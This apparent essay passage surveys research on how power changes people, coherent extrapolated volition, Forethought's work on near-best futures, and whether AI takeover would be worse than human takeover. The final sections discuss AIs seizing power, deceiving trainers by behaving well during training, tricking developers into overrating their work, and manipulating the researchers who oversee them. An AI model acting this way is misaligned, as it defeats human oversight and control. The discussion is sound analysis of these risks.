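The second experiment tested whether leaders would break their own rules. Before anyone had a role, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. Then 168 of them led for fifteen rounds, 72 of whom received extra followers and later the extra option. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option in advance, 47% of those with little power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. Leaders who had scored high on honesty in an earlier personality test took less at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone, though this result comes from one fairly small sample and needs repeating.

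Bendahan and colleagues explain such behaviour with a simple model:

satisfaction = money − guilt per point × points taken beyond what seems fair

Suppose a leader values each point at $1, and taking a point unfairly causes guilt that feels as bad as losing $1.20. The leader takes only the fair amount. If power reduces the guilt to 80 cents, the same leader takes every available point. In this model, a modest change in the balance between two motives can make a decent leader completely selfish.

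The experiments don't prove that power reduced anyone's guilt. The fourth option offered three times the prize, and when a leader had three followers, the ordinary selfish option took 20 points from each instead of 60 from one. A leader might accept the first but refuse the second without any change in values. Outside the laboratory, however, power also brings bigger prizes and more thinly spread harm, so the results are still a warning.

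Older studies often asked people to remember or imagine having power, and some have replicated poorly. In 2015, researchers repeated a famous experiment on "power poses" with about five times as many people. The poses made people feel more powerful but did not change their hormones or their willingness to take risks.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), the largest review, covers 813 samples and nearly 270,000 participants. It reports that power makes people bolder and more attentive to rewards, mostly by changing how they feel. Tyler Sabey, who led the review, says in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) that power "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". Powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive and make rash decisions.

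*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from almost 15,000 people and found no significant overall effect of power on helpful behaviour. The effect seemed to depend on whether others could see the behaviour. Power raised helpful behaviour by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect, when it was visible to others, and lowered it by an estimated 0.37 when it was not, though the fall could be due to chance. The paper also found that power made people more responsive to appeals to their own interest, but not to appeals to altruism.

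This would fit Plato's story, but only 23 of the 106 results come from studies that clearly made behaviour public or private. More than a dozen results in the published table also have a sign that doesn't match their margin of error, so the figures need checking. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) also provides evidence against that story, finding that power encouraged even helpful acts that did nothing for the helper's standing.

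Holding power may also restrain people. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, reviewed 245 samples and found that feeling powerful predicts bold behaviour better than holding power does. Once they separated the two, holding power even made people more restrained in some respects, perhaps because real office brings duties and scrutiny that an imagined one lacks.

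The people under a powerful person can change too. *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which one member of each group could punish the others. Participants generally agreed that it was wrong for this person to contribute too little while forcing others to contribute more. But participants who were randomly exposed to this behaviour came to think it less wrong than those who were not. Public objections to a ruler's conduct might therefore weaken as the conduct gets worse.

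These studies show that power can change what people do, even when they did not seek it. They can't show whether power changes people's motives or lets them act on motives they already had. Either way, choosing whom to emulate is difficult, because good conduct in a person with little power is weak evidence of what that person would do with a great deal. The experiments also involved small sums and lasted hours at most, so the 19% is not a forecast of how rulers would behave.

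### Rulers who enjoy cruelty

Some people would be dangerous even if power did not change them. Althaus and Baumann focus on people unusually high in four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that such people often want power badly and are good at getting it, citing Hitler, Stalin and Mao. With advanced AI and uploading, a dictator of this kind might rule permanently, with nobody to restrain his cruelty.

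Althaus and Baumann acknowledge weaknesses in the historical argument. Political instability and extreme ideologies may explain the atrocities better than personality does, and historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. They still think personality matters in autocracies, because some autocrats, such as Marcus Aurelius and Mikhail Gorbachev, pursued fairly good policies.

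Like Shulman, they recommend screening the first people to be emulated. They want researchers to develop tests that are hard to cheat, perhaps using brain scans, because the most dangerous candidates would be clever and self-controlled enough to lie on questionnaires and charm their referees. A government could misuse such tests by declaring its opponents psychopaths.

Even a good test would miss some malevolent people. Suppose that 1% of candidates are malevolent, and that a test catches 90% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 candidates, it would reject nine malevolent people and about 50 harmless ones, and it would pass one malevolent person. If most ems descended from a thousand people who had passed, as Hanson's upper figure would allow, about one of them would be malevolent and might have billions of copies. Testers could do better by putting many copies of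 each candidate through staged temptations, as Shulman proposes. But the leaders in Bendahan's experiments were ordinary students, so ordinary people with too much power would still be a problem even if testing removed every malevolent candidate.

### How a muddled mind might be safer

Mixed motives also have advantages. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable genie that enforces one consistent moral theory throughout the universe. Depending on the theory, it might fill the universe with tiny minds repeating one blissful moment, or painlessly kill everyone to end suffering. They use these cases to show that human values are hard to specify, but the cases are also a reason to think that a mind with mixed motives may be safer than a consistent one, since almost any human would stop long before the end out of pity, disgust or boredom.

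Many human wants are also easy to satisfy. The surgeon can eat only so many dinners, and vast extra resources would do little for his friendships. Like the heir who wanted only five units of each good, he might leave most resources to others. His ambition is harder to satisfy because he wants to be the best, which means having more than everyone else. Two people with this wish could keep competing however rich they both became.

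Conflicting motives may restrain people less as they grow richer. At present, the surgeon usually spends his time on things other than his grudge. If his em controlled a million times its present resources, it could give its children everything they wanted, fund a thousand hospitals, and still have plenty left to torment simulated copies of the colleague. Spending a thousandth of a budget on cruelty could do a great deal of harm, just as spending that share on a neglected value can do a great deal of good, as the earlier example of the ten goods showed.

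It matters, then, whether a kind person only spends some of his resources on helping others or also refuses to use the rest in certain ways. The surgeon seems to be kind in both senses. He wants to help his patients, and he would be horrified to catch himself torturing anyone. If his em kept this horror, it could be trusted with a galaxy's resources even if it held a grudge. If power weakened the horror, as the model of guilt assumes, the em would have both the wish and the means to be cruel.

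Variety between people also offers protection, because someone who wants to turn the world into a shrine to himself will meet opposition from nearly everyone else. Althaus and Baumann add that different roles suit different personalities. For instance, very trusting people are easy to exploit, and a little narcissism may help an entrepreneur. Althaus and Baumann would therefore select only against the most extreme dark traits. But the protection from variety depends on people having comparable power. It would weaken if billions of workers were copies of a few hundred people, or if one person's AI systems could defeat everyone else's.

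### When a divided mind can edit itself

Besides being edited by an employer, an em might edit itself. Suppose the surgeon's em owns its hardware and can change its own desires. It might end the conflict by deleting either its craving for whisky or its wish to be sober.

Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires, such as the wish to be rid of the craving, a second-order desire. The surgeon's em would have this wish on most days, but what it wants varies from one moment to the next. If such wishes decided which edits to make, as seems natural, the outcome would depend on when the edit happened.

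Permanent edits favour the mood in which the em is quickest to make them. Suppose the em gives in to its craving one evening in ten, and on those evenings would immediately delete its wish to be sober. On the other nine it would like to delete the craving, but it is cautious about permanent changes and does so only one time in a hundred. On any given evening there is a 10% chance of the first edit and a 0.9% chance of the second. The em therefore has about a 92% chance of deleting its wish to be sober before it deletes the craving, even though it opposes the craving nine evenings out of ten.

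A waiting period would help. Suppose the em had to make the same request on seven evenings in a row, and asked whenever it was in the relevant mood. Deleting the craving would take an average of 11 evenings, and deleting the wish to be sober would take about 30,000 years. These figures assume that each evening's mood is independent of the last, which is too generous, since a craving that follows a death in the family can last for weeks.

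A waiting period might not stop a series of small edits. Sotala imagines someone who has a bad day and edits their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems a little less repellent, so they make another small change, and then another. The person who judges each new edit has already been changed by the last one. The swapped-photograph experiment suggests that this person might also sincerely explain why they had wanted the change all along. Bostrom's safety pact, in which a trusted copy can reverse an upgrade, would make this gradual change harder, but a copy saved on a bad evening might approve of edits that a copy saved the next morning would reverse.

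The calmer and more persistent wish isn't always the better one. Suppose the sugar planter calmly believes in slavery nine evenings out of ten but pities the people he has enslaved on the tenth. If he could edit himself, a seven-day waiting period would protect his belief and let him delete his pity within a fortnight. Muehlhauser and Helm would want him to learn more before anyone relied on his considered wishes, but he might remove the feeling that would have prompted him to learn.

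An em could also avoid choosing by copying itself. One copy of the surgeon could delete the craving and another could delete the wish to be sober. The surgeon's inner conflict would then become a competition between the copies, and employers would probably hire the sober one. If the planter split himself in the same way, the copy without pity might well prosper more.

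## Whether reflection and bargaining would bring inherited values to a near-best future

The planter who deletes his pity acts on what he wants at that moment, which may differ from what he would want on reflection. If an AI could work out what everyone would want on reflection and act on it, the surgeon's grudge and the planter's belief in slavery might do little lasting harm.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed the best-known method. A superintelligence would predict what every living person would want under better conditions for thinking, and act where those wishes agreed.

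### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Although Fred's decision is box A, Yudkowsky calls box B his "volition" because Fred would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

For harder questions, the AI would need a detailed model of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete reading of his brain state. It would predict how his wishes would change if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and "had grown up farther together" with everyone else. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, that he made up the reason afterwards, and that he believes hatred never justifies killing. A Fred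 with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves it out of his volition. It would probably side with the surgeon's wish to be sober for similar reasons.

The planter is a harder case. If he knew more about the people he had enslaved and had grown up among them, he might well change his mind. But if he had deleted his pity before the AI read his brain, learning more about them might not change his mind. The AI could perhaps reconstruct what he used to be like, but it would need a reason to prefer the earlier version of him to the later one.

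When combining people's wishes, the AI would track how reliable each prediction was. It would give a wish less weight if it couldn't predict the wish confidently, if the wish contradicted itself, or if the person as they are today would struggle to understand it. It would also consider how strongly people held a wish as well as how many held it, so a strong and clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%.

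The AI would also need more agreement to cause something than to prevent it. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive today could follow. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it might stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, adds that the AI should not interfere where people would still disagree. For example, it would protect everyone from a paperclip maximiser but let them choose their own pizza toppings.

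Yudkowsky treated even these rules as provisional. The procedure's main task is to work out what procedure people would prefer and then replace itself with that one.

### What its designers would still have to choose

Someone has to write the starting version, and different starting versions might lead to different final ones. Designers would have to decide whom to include. Arbital proposes including everyone now alive, with equal weight, and adding animals or the dead only if those people's extrapolated wishes favor it. One reader replied that a rich person could argue just as well for weighting people by their present influence, and a traditionalist for including everybody who has ever lived. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Brain emulation would make the choice harder. If one person had a billion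 copies, the outcome could depend on whether the copies counted as one person or a billion.

Another choice is whether anyone should check the result. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. The judge could catch a fatal mistake in the program that might otherwise go unnoticed. But Yudkowsky expects something about any good future to horrify us, much as life in 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, so the judge might also veto an improvement.

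Arbital also considers what would happen if 90% of people, even after reflection, would happily own conscious artificial slaves. It proposes extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors separately and letting them accept or reject the whole plan. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's thinking that would, if given power, ignore everyone else's interests. If the contributors rejected that plan too, the AI would shut down. This protects the slaves only if the contributors are better than most people, and if the project had been run in 1750, the planter might have been a contributor.

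Arbital considers the procedure much too difficult for a first advanced AI, but suggests that rival groups could agree in advance to use it later, once a more limited AI had dealt with the immediate dangers. They wouldn't need to agree about morality, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to run an experiment. The comparison holds only if people would reach roughly the same conclusions on reflection, because an experiment on the electron gives everyone the same answer.

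### What a future without disaster could miss

In August 2025, Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays led by the philosopher William MacAskill about how good the future would be if humanity avoided catastrophe. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) uses a scale on which extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future, reached only if things went exceptionally well, scores 1. A near-best future scores at least 0.9 and a "mostly-great" one at least 0.5. The scores are defined by comparison with gambles, so getting a future that scores 0.4 for certain is worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

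Few people would accept such a coin toss in place of what Forethought calls "common-sense utopia", a future in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely on a restored Earth or beyond it, with no war and very little suffering. Forethought argues that this future could still miss most of the available value through a flaw its inhabitants never notice. For example, they might own digital minds that enjoy serving them, or fill their lives with bliss when friendship and knowledge matter more.

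Forethought illustrates the effect of single flaws by multiplying several scores together:

value of the future = score₁ × score₂ × score₃ × score₄ × score₅

The scores might stand for how well a civilisation handles issues such as population size, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. A civilisation that scored 0.9 on all five would have a value of only 0.59. If the scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value is about 0.03. That is roughly 7% of the value of a future at the 99.9th percentile, which is itself only about 0.48.

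This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If societies that did well on one score did equally well on the other four, the average value would be one-sixth, more than five times as high. Adding more scores would push the average towards zero. One critic points out that the formula can never give a negative result, although a civilisation that spread suffering among animals or digital minds could be worse than none. The formula illustrates how one flaw could spoil a future, but it gives little evidence of how likely that is.

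Scale is another reason why a pleasant future might fall short. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value rises in proportion to the resources put to good use, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. If there is a limit to how much good humanity can add, a near-best future may be easier to reach, but not always. When good and bad have separate limits, the total bad in a vast civilisation might approach its limit even if bad things were extremely rare. In one of Forethought's models, spending one part in 10²² of all resources on bad things is enough to rule out a mostly-great future.

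### Why agreement about health, wealth and freedom may not last

People with very different moral views agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that this is weak evidence that they share the values that matter, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both build hospitals. But once everyone is healthy and engineers can redesign minds, the first might build minds in constant bliss with hardly any wishes, while the second would build minds with ambitious wishes and fulfil them.

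Some present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until 1890, when its president reported a revelation against it after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. The fact that the walkers are still close together after ten metres is no evidence that they will be after a hundred miles.

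Past moral progress gives some grounds for hope, but much of it happened because people protested injustices they were suffering. Chickens can't protest, and designers could create digital minds that never complain. If an employer removed a brain emulation's wish for free evenings, the emulation would not campaign to get them back.

### How many people would act on what is right?

Even if reflection led everyone to the same moral view, they might not act on it. Forethought distinguishes wanting particular things that happen to be good from wanting to do whatever is good, which philosophers call a desire for the good *de dicto*. A woman who gives money to the poor might believe that this is the best use of it, yet carry on if she learned that something else was better. Only someone who wanted to do whatever is good would change course.

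Most people have little of this motive in everyday life. Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You would probably still buy it even if you suspected that, after long reflection, you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. Similarly, the surgeon would be unlikely to give up evenings with his children because an AI predicted that a wiser version of him would spend them operating.

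Great wealth might lead people to do more good. They soon run out of ways to benefit from extra money, so even a weak wish to do good could end up directing most of a vast fortune. But wishes to outdo other people, like the surgeon's ambition, have no natural limit. Forethought estimates that billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This doesn't suggest that generosity automatically takes over once someone has enough, but it is weak evidence about people millions of times richer, and some billionaires plan to give much more when they die.

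Forethought's main argument against expecting widespread agreement applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, they may be so strange that people would not want to act on them, or would avoid learning them. If there are none, nothing guides different people's reflections to the same conclusion. Even two people who ended up wanting as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest and what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

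Human ancestry would be most valuable if humans would agree with one another after reflection but AIs would not agree with them. Forethought thinks this combination is less likely than people assume. If the best futures are a very narrow target, the preferences that humans share are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something outside human nature would have to lead them there, such as much better arguments for the correct view, and those arguments might persuade AIs and aliens too. But this reasoning depends on the target being narrow. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best, a broad similarity among humans might be enough to reach one of them.

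### The estimates and the objections

MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. The arguments about agreement and trade raised his estimate towards 10%. Further analysis then lowered it slightly, to 5–10%, a considered judgment rather than the output of a model.

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) uses a similar figure to argue that people who care about the long-term future should pay more attention to its quality. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and would then achieve 10% of the possible value. The expected value is 80% × 10%, or 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future perfect if humanity survived would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. The two gains are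 equal when the chance of survival equals the share of value achieved, as it would here for someone who gave humanity only a 10% chance of surviving. MacAskill also accepts that a larger problem may be harder to solve.

One reader objected that survival may not be good, since humanity might create enormous numbers of suffering digital minds. MacAskill agreed that this was an important point. Another reader doubted that anyone knows how to improve the future reliably. For instance, giving digital minds rights might protect them, but if those rights included voting, digital minds would soon outnumber human voters and take control.

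Another objection is that Forethought's own arguments suggest humanity will probably miss the best futures, so it might be wiser to try to make ordinary futures somewhat better than to aim for the best ones. One of the series' authors replied that he hoped the same steps, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power, would usually serve both aims. But the aims could conflict if the only route to the best future passed through worse ones.

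In an interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill argued that we know too little about the best future to aim directly at it, and that locking in today's best guesses could make their mistakes permanent. He would rather aim for what he calls "viatopia", a society with little risk of catastrophe, many moral views and careful ways of making large decisions.

### Two ways to use the same resources

Two thoughtful people could have very different ideal futures if they disagree about population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's lifetime wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, and a life below that level reduces the total value even if the person is glad to be alive.

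Suppose planners have 10,000 units of resources, and each life's wellbeing depends on its share of them:

wellbeing = 2 × √(resources per life) − 1

A planner who holds the total view does best with 10,000 lives that use one unit each. If the critical level is 4, a planner who holds the critical-level view does best with 400 lives that use 25 units each. The table also includes a compromise in which each life uses nine units.

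| Future | Lives | Wellbeing per life | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | −30,000 |
| Compromise | 1,111 | 5 | 5,556 | 1,111 |
| Spacious | 400 | 9 | 3,600 | 2,000 |

The first planner sees the spacious future as a disappointment that achieves 36% of what was possible. Everyone in the crowded future has a life worth living, but the second planner sees it as a catastrophe, 15 times as bad as the spacious future is good.

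More thought may not lead people to agree about population ethics. The total view implies that, for any number of wonderful lives, a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better. A critical-level view avoids this, but it implies that adding happy people can make the world worse. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* notes that philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy a certain set of principles that all seem obvious. People therefore have to give up at least one of these principles, and they may not all give up the same one.

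The choice would matter very soon in an economy of ems. Suppose an employer runs a million copies of one em for a day each and then deletes them. If a good 80-year life has a wellbeing of 9, one day of it contributes about 0.0003. If each copy counts as a separate life, the million copies add about 300 on the total view but subtract about 4 million on the critical-level view. If all those days instead belong to one very long life, both planners would call the result good. The critical-level verdict on the employer could therefore depend on whether the copies count as one person or many.

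### How trade could satisfy both sides

Forethought considers trade between people with different values the most likely route to a mostly-great future. Suppose two equally powerful groups are dividing 20 billion galaxies. The "home group" cares only about how much of the Milky Way it controls, while the "expanders" want as many resources as possible, wherever those resources are. An even split gives each group half the Milky Way and half of everything else, so each gets 50% of what it could have had.

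The home group has no use for its distant galaxies, so it trades them all to the expanders for the expanders' half of the Milky Way. The expanders gain about 10 billion galaxies and give up half of one. Both groups now have almost everything they want.

| Arrangement | Home group gets | Expanders get |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, no trade | 50% | 50% |
| Even split, then trade | 100% | just under 100% |
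| Home group starts with a tenth of everything, then trade | 100% | just under 100% |
| Expanders claim everything first | 0% | 100% |

The third arrangement shows that a fairly weak group can do very well if it wants something that others hardly value. People who care about the welfare of digital minds might similarly pay others to treat those minds well, if good treatment was cheap. Advanced AI could help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody could break.

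Trade can also work when one use of resources serves two aims. A group that values only bliss and a group that values only wisdom could create minds that are both blissful and wise. But if two groups want to devote the same resources to worshipping different gods, they may have nothing to exchange. Forethought therefore expects little from trade between groups that each want all the resources for one very specific purpose.

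The two planners in population ethics have this problem. Their compromise gives each of them 56% of the best possible result by their own standard, which is just enough to count as mostly-great. But if they would otherwise split the resources evenly and each build what they liked, the first planner, who holds the total view, would score the split at 6,800 and reject a compromise worth 5,556. The second would score the split at −14,000, because owning half the resources doesn't prevent crowded lives in the other half. The least crowded future that would leave the first planner no worse off than the split has about 1,890 lives with a wellbeing of 3.6 each. The second planner would accept it because it is better than the split, but would still score it at about −750, which is worse than an empty universe.

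### Unequal power and threats

What people can get from a bargain thus depends on what would happen without one. If the expanders' ships reached every galaxy first, the home group would have nothing to offer. The expanders would lose almost nothing by giving it the Milky Way, but only kindness would lead them to do so. Majority rule can cause a similar problem, because a majority might ban something it merely finds distasteful but that matters enormously to a few people.

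The timing of bargaining also matters. People who are still poor by future standards may happily trade distant galaxies for health and comfort. Once they have both, they may want more galaxies instead.

If very few people hold power, the right values may not be represented at all. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. A ruling group of ten people chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of including such a person. If most ems descended from a thousand randomly chosen people, the chance would be about 63%, but it would fall to 0.1% for a view that only one person in a million would reach. Employers would not choose people to emulate at random, though, and they might avoid those prepared to act on unwelcome moral conclusions.

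Threats could do more damage than any of this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources. Bob is worse off if he gives in, and even worse off if he refuses and she carries out the threat. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, because they have more to protect and may be unwilling to make threats themselves.

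In a note added to Arbital's account in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a related flaw in one method of combining people's wishes. In that method, if negotiations fail, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose 99% of people would create a future that everyone scores at 1, and the other 1% sincerely want to create a hell that everyone else scores at −100. The expected result of the lottery for everyone else is:

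0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

An empty future scores 0, so everyone else would rather have nothing than face the lottery. The 1% could therefore demand all the resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this rules out using such a lottery as the fallback. He adds that people who can't reliably spot such problems, possibly including himself, are not smart enough to carry out his proposal.

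The same arithmetic applies to threats that people carry out. If resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good, spending 1% of them on carrying out threats would cancel the value of the other 99%. Forethought thinks preventing such threats would justify large sacrifices, but it isn't sure all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. Little public research exists on the problem, partly because writing about threats may encourage them.

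### AIs that reason about values as people would

AIs would do much of the reflecting and negotiating in these plans, so the results would depend on how they reason about values. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes philosophy as partly a way of extending familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases. People compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles, and revise either until the two fit. Someone who accepts using pigs in medical experiments may come to oppose it, or may refine the principle that seemed to forbid it.

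Carlsmith suspects that there is often no objectively correct way to do this, particularly in ethics. People may still care how an AI does it, because they want the AI to extend their ideas as they would on reflection. An AI could start with the surgeon's exact values and still reach conclusions he would never endorse, if it gave more weight than he would to simple principles and less to his horror at their implications.

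He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to reason in the way people would want, but getting them to do so is harder because no experiment shows that a moral argument is right. Engineers, by contrast, can test a bridge, and forecasters can wait to see whether a prediction comes true. Training an AI on the judgments of human experts would help only where those experts can recognise good reasoning.

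Manipulation is his main example of a case where mistakes could be disastrous. Most people object to brainwashing and accept honest argument, but they have no clear rule for cases in between, such as an emotional appeal. A superintelligent AI would know in advance how a person would respond to almost anything it said. It might foresee that the person would approve of a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. Asking the person which description is fair would raise the same problem, as would predicting their reflective wishes if those depended on the order in which they heard the arguments.

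Carlsmith doesn't think people must solve every philosophical problem before building powerful AI. Some disputes matter little, such as whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program counts as alive, and people can correct many other mistakes later. He would start with the instruction-following AIs he proposes elsewhere, which need no subtle philosophy to see that they shouldn't kill everyone or lie about their aims. He would then use these AIs to study how people reason and to check whether later AIs reason similarly. Researchers could also give AIs a chance to reflect on their values in a secure setting and see what values they end up with.

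This order of work suits questions that can wait, such as how to divide up distant galaxies, but the problem of manipulation has to be dealt with sooner, because the AIs that help with the research may already be able to manipulate the researchers.

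## Rule by humans compared with rule by AIs

An AI that could manipulate the people checking it might end up with the power they meant to keep. How bad that would be depends on what those people would have done with that power. Human values could fall far short of the best possible values and still be much better than the likely alternative.

The comparison also depends on which humans rule. AI rule might be better than rule by one person who seized the world with the help of obedient AIs, but worse than broad human control. Such a person would have only his own conscience to restrain him. Under broad human control, millions of people share power through elections, courts, markets and rival countries, and they can stop one another.

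### When a person or an AI seizes power

Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI taking over the world would be less bad than a person or small group using AI to do so. He says this in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he presents as a rough note.

Davidson's first argument is about training. Evolution favored selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors whenever these helped them reproduce, and children still benefit from many small selfish acts that nobody notices. Developers can try to reward an AI only for good conduct, and they can watch it far more closely than any parent can watch a child. They will make mistakes, such as rewarding an AI that tricks them into overrating its work, but nobody designed evolution to reward good conduct. He therefore expects the average future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen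 person.

The average AI might never seize power, however, so we have to compare the AIs that would seize power with the people who would. Suppose we score minds by how good their values are, using invented numbers. People average 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. AIs average 70, but their standard deviation is 30 because nobody knows what they will want. If scores follow a bell curve and only minds that score below 30 seize power, the people who do so average about 26 and the AIs about 16. The AIs that seize power are therefore about 10 points worse than the people who do, even though AIs are 20 points better on average.

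Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AIs. Whether a mind seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what it wants in the long run. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make an AI accept human control, but they might still have succeeded in making it want good things. If accepting human control were unrelated to wanting good things in the example, the AIs that took over would still average 70.

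A human willing to seize the world is likely to have the dark traits that Althaus and Baumann describe, and may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, motives that developers would try not to encourage in an AI. Davidson also expects an AI that could take over to be too intelligent to make a disastrous mistake in an exchange of threats, though a human ruler who followed AI advice would be just as safe from such mistakes. He allows that a ruler who had hurt people to get ahead might behave better once he had everything.

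One of Davidson's caveats weakens the argument about training. Developers are running out of internet text, so future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks such as games, programming and AI research, with a program scoring the results. This could give them drives to use resources well, to avoid unnecessary work, or even to dislike a clock that shows a task running late. An AI with such drives might use much of the universe for something no human would value, even if it weren't cruel. Davidson still expects it to create a lot of value, because it would also have had some training in kindness. He suggests that developers train programming AIs in simulated companies with colleagues and customers, and sometimes check how the AIs treat them.

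### How readers replied

An AI's good behavior in training may reveal very little about its goals. One reader commenting on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that an AI clever enough to take over would also understand that behaving well in training serves almost any goal. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would behave as well as one that cared about people, and training would reward both equally.

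Another reader thought that everything depends on how hard it is to give AIs good values. If it is easy, even an AI that took over would probably have fairly good values, but if it is hard, takeover is more likely and the AI's values will be worse. This reader would have accepted Davidson's view if developers had kept to training on text plus a little feedback, but expected them to rely much more on rewarding results. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview (*Ryan Greenblatt*) that companies were presumably already training AIs this way on small research tasks and could do much more of it.

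AIs also sometimes learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. One system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers, presumably because doctors often photograph tumours next to rulers. This example supports Davidson's view that AIs will care about things humans can understand, since a ruler is an ordinary human concept. But an AI could pursue a goal that humans understand, such as filling the universe with rulers, and still produce nothing of value.

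A human ruler would at least be likely to keep other people alive, since someone who wants to be loved, admired or feared needs people who can feel that way. One reader doubted that this desire would save anyone, because past conquerors also kept people alive for their labour and cooperation. A ruler who could build companions funnier, more attractive and more loyal than any human might replace almost everybody. The reader who first argued that a ruler would keep people alive thought most people would still want human company.

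One reader argued that if people survived under a human ruler, the world might recover, because human rulers die, grow attached to people and change their minds. Davidson's side replied that a ruler would ask his AIs how to make his power permanent. The reader agreed, but still thought a human would be easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligence. This seems right for the first years of a dictatorship, but this difference would shrink as the ruler acted on the AIs' advice.

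How people gain power also affects what kind of rulers they are likely to be. Someone who stole an obedient AI from a laboratory and used it to rule the world would probably be more ruthless than the people who would control it if the laboratory kept it secure.

These replies mostly concern a dictator. Broad human control also has problems, and one reader wasn't confident that the future would be good even if the US government controlled the most powerful AIs. Carlsmith and AI Impacts, a research group, both point out that people who mostly agree today might choose very different futures if they had much more power. Under broad control, however, none of them could impose a choice on everyone else.

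### How much value would AI rule keep?

Matthew Barnett, a critic of the usual arguments about AI risk, started the forum discussion *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (December 2023), in which he and Greenblatt tried to estimate how much value would be lost if AIs took control instead of humans. Greenblatt guessed that AIs that had taken over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control, and that aliens would achieve 50–90%. In a similar discussion, one participant put human control at about four times the value of AI control, which falls within Greenblatt's range. The same participant thought that having personal control would be about three times better than human control in general. Almost anybody could think this about themselves, which is one reason for people to share power.

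One reason Greenblatt gave in other comments is that he expects thoughtful people who reflect for a very long time to end up with values close to his own, and expects this much less of AIs. Even if two minds both wanted to create good experiences, one's favourite use of a computer might be a hundred times worse by the other's standard. He also doubts that human selfishness would waste most resources. If nine people in ten spent their wealth competing for land on Earth or the best-looking stars, the tenth could buy most of the computing power cheaply and use it to do good.

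He would be content for humans to keep perhaps a millionth of all resources to continue human civilisation, and for carefully chosen successors to use most of the rest. But he thinks people should choose those successors slowly instead of accepting whichever AIs seize power. He quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who warns that AIs may resemble the companies we create as much as the children we raise. For example, an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing something like profit.

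Barnett found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs, since AIs learn from human writing and their developers will try hard to give them human values. He doesn't think a takeover would be strong evidence that the developers had failed. Humans also hide their motives, and what someone says they would do as world dictator might differ from what they would really do. He sees no reason to draw a moral boundary around the human species, and thinks he might identify more with a language model trained on his own data than with humanity.

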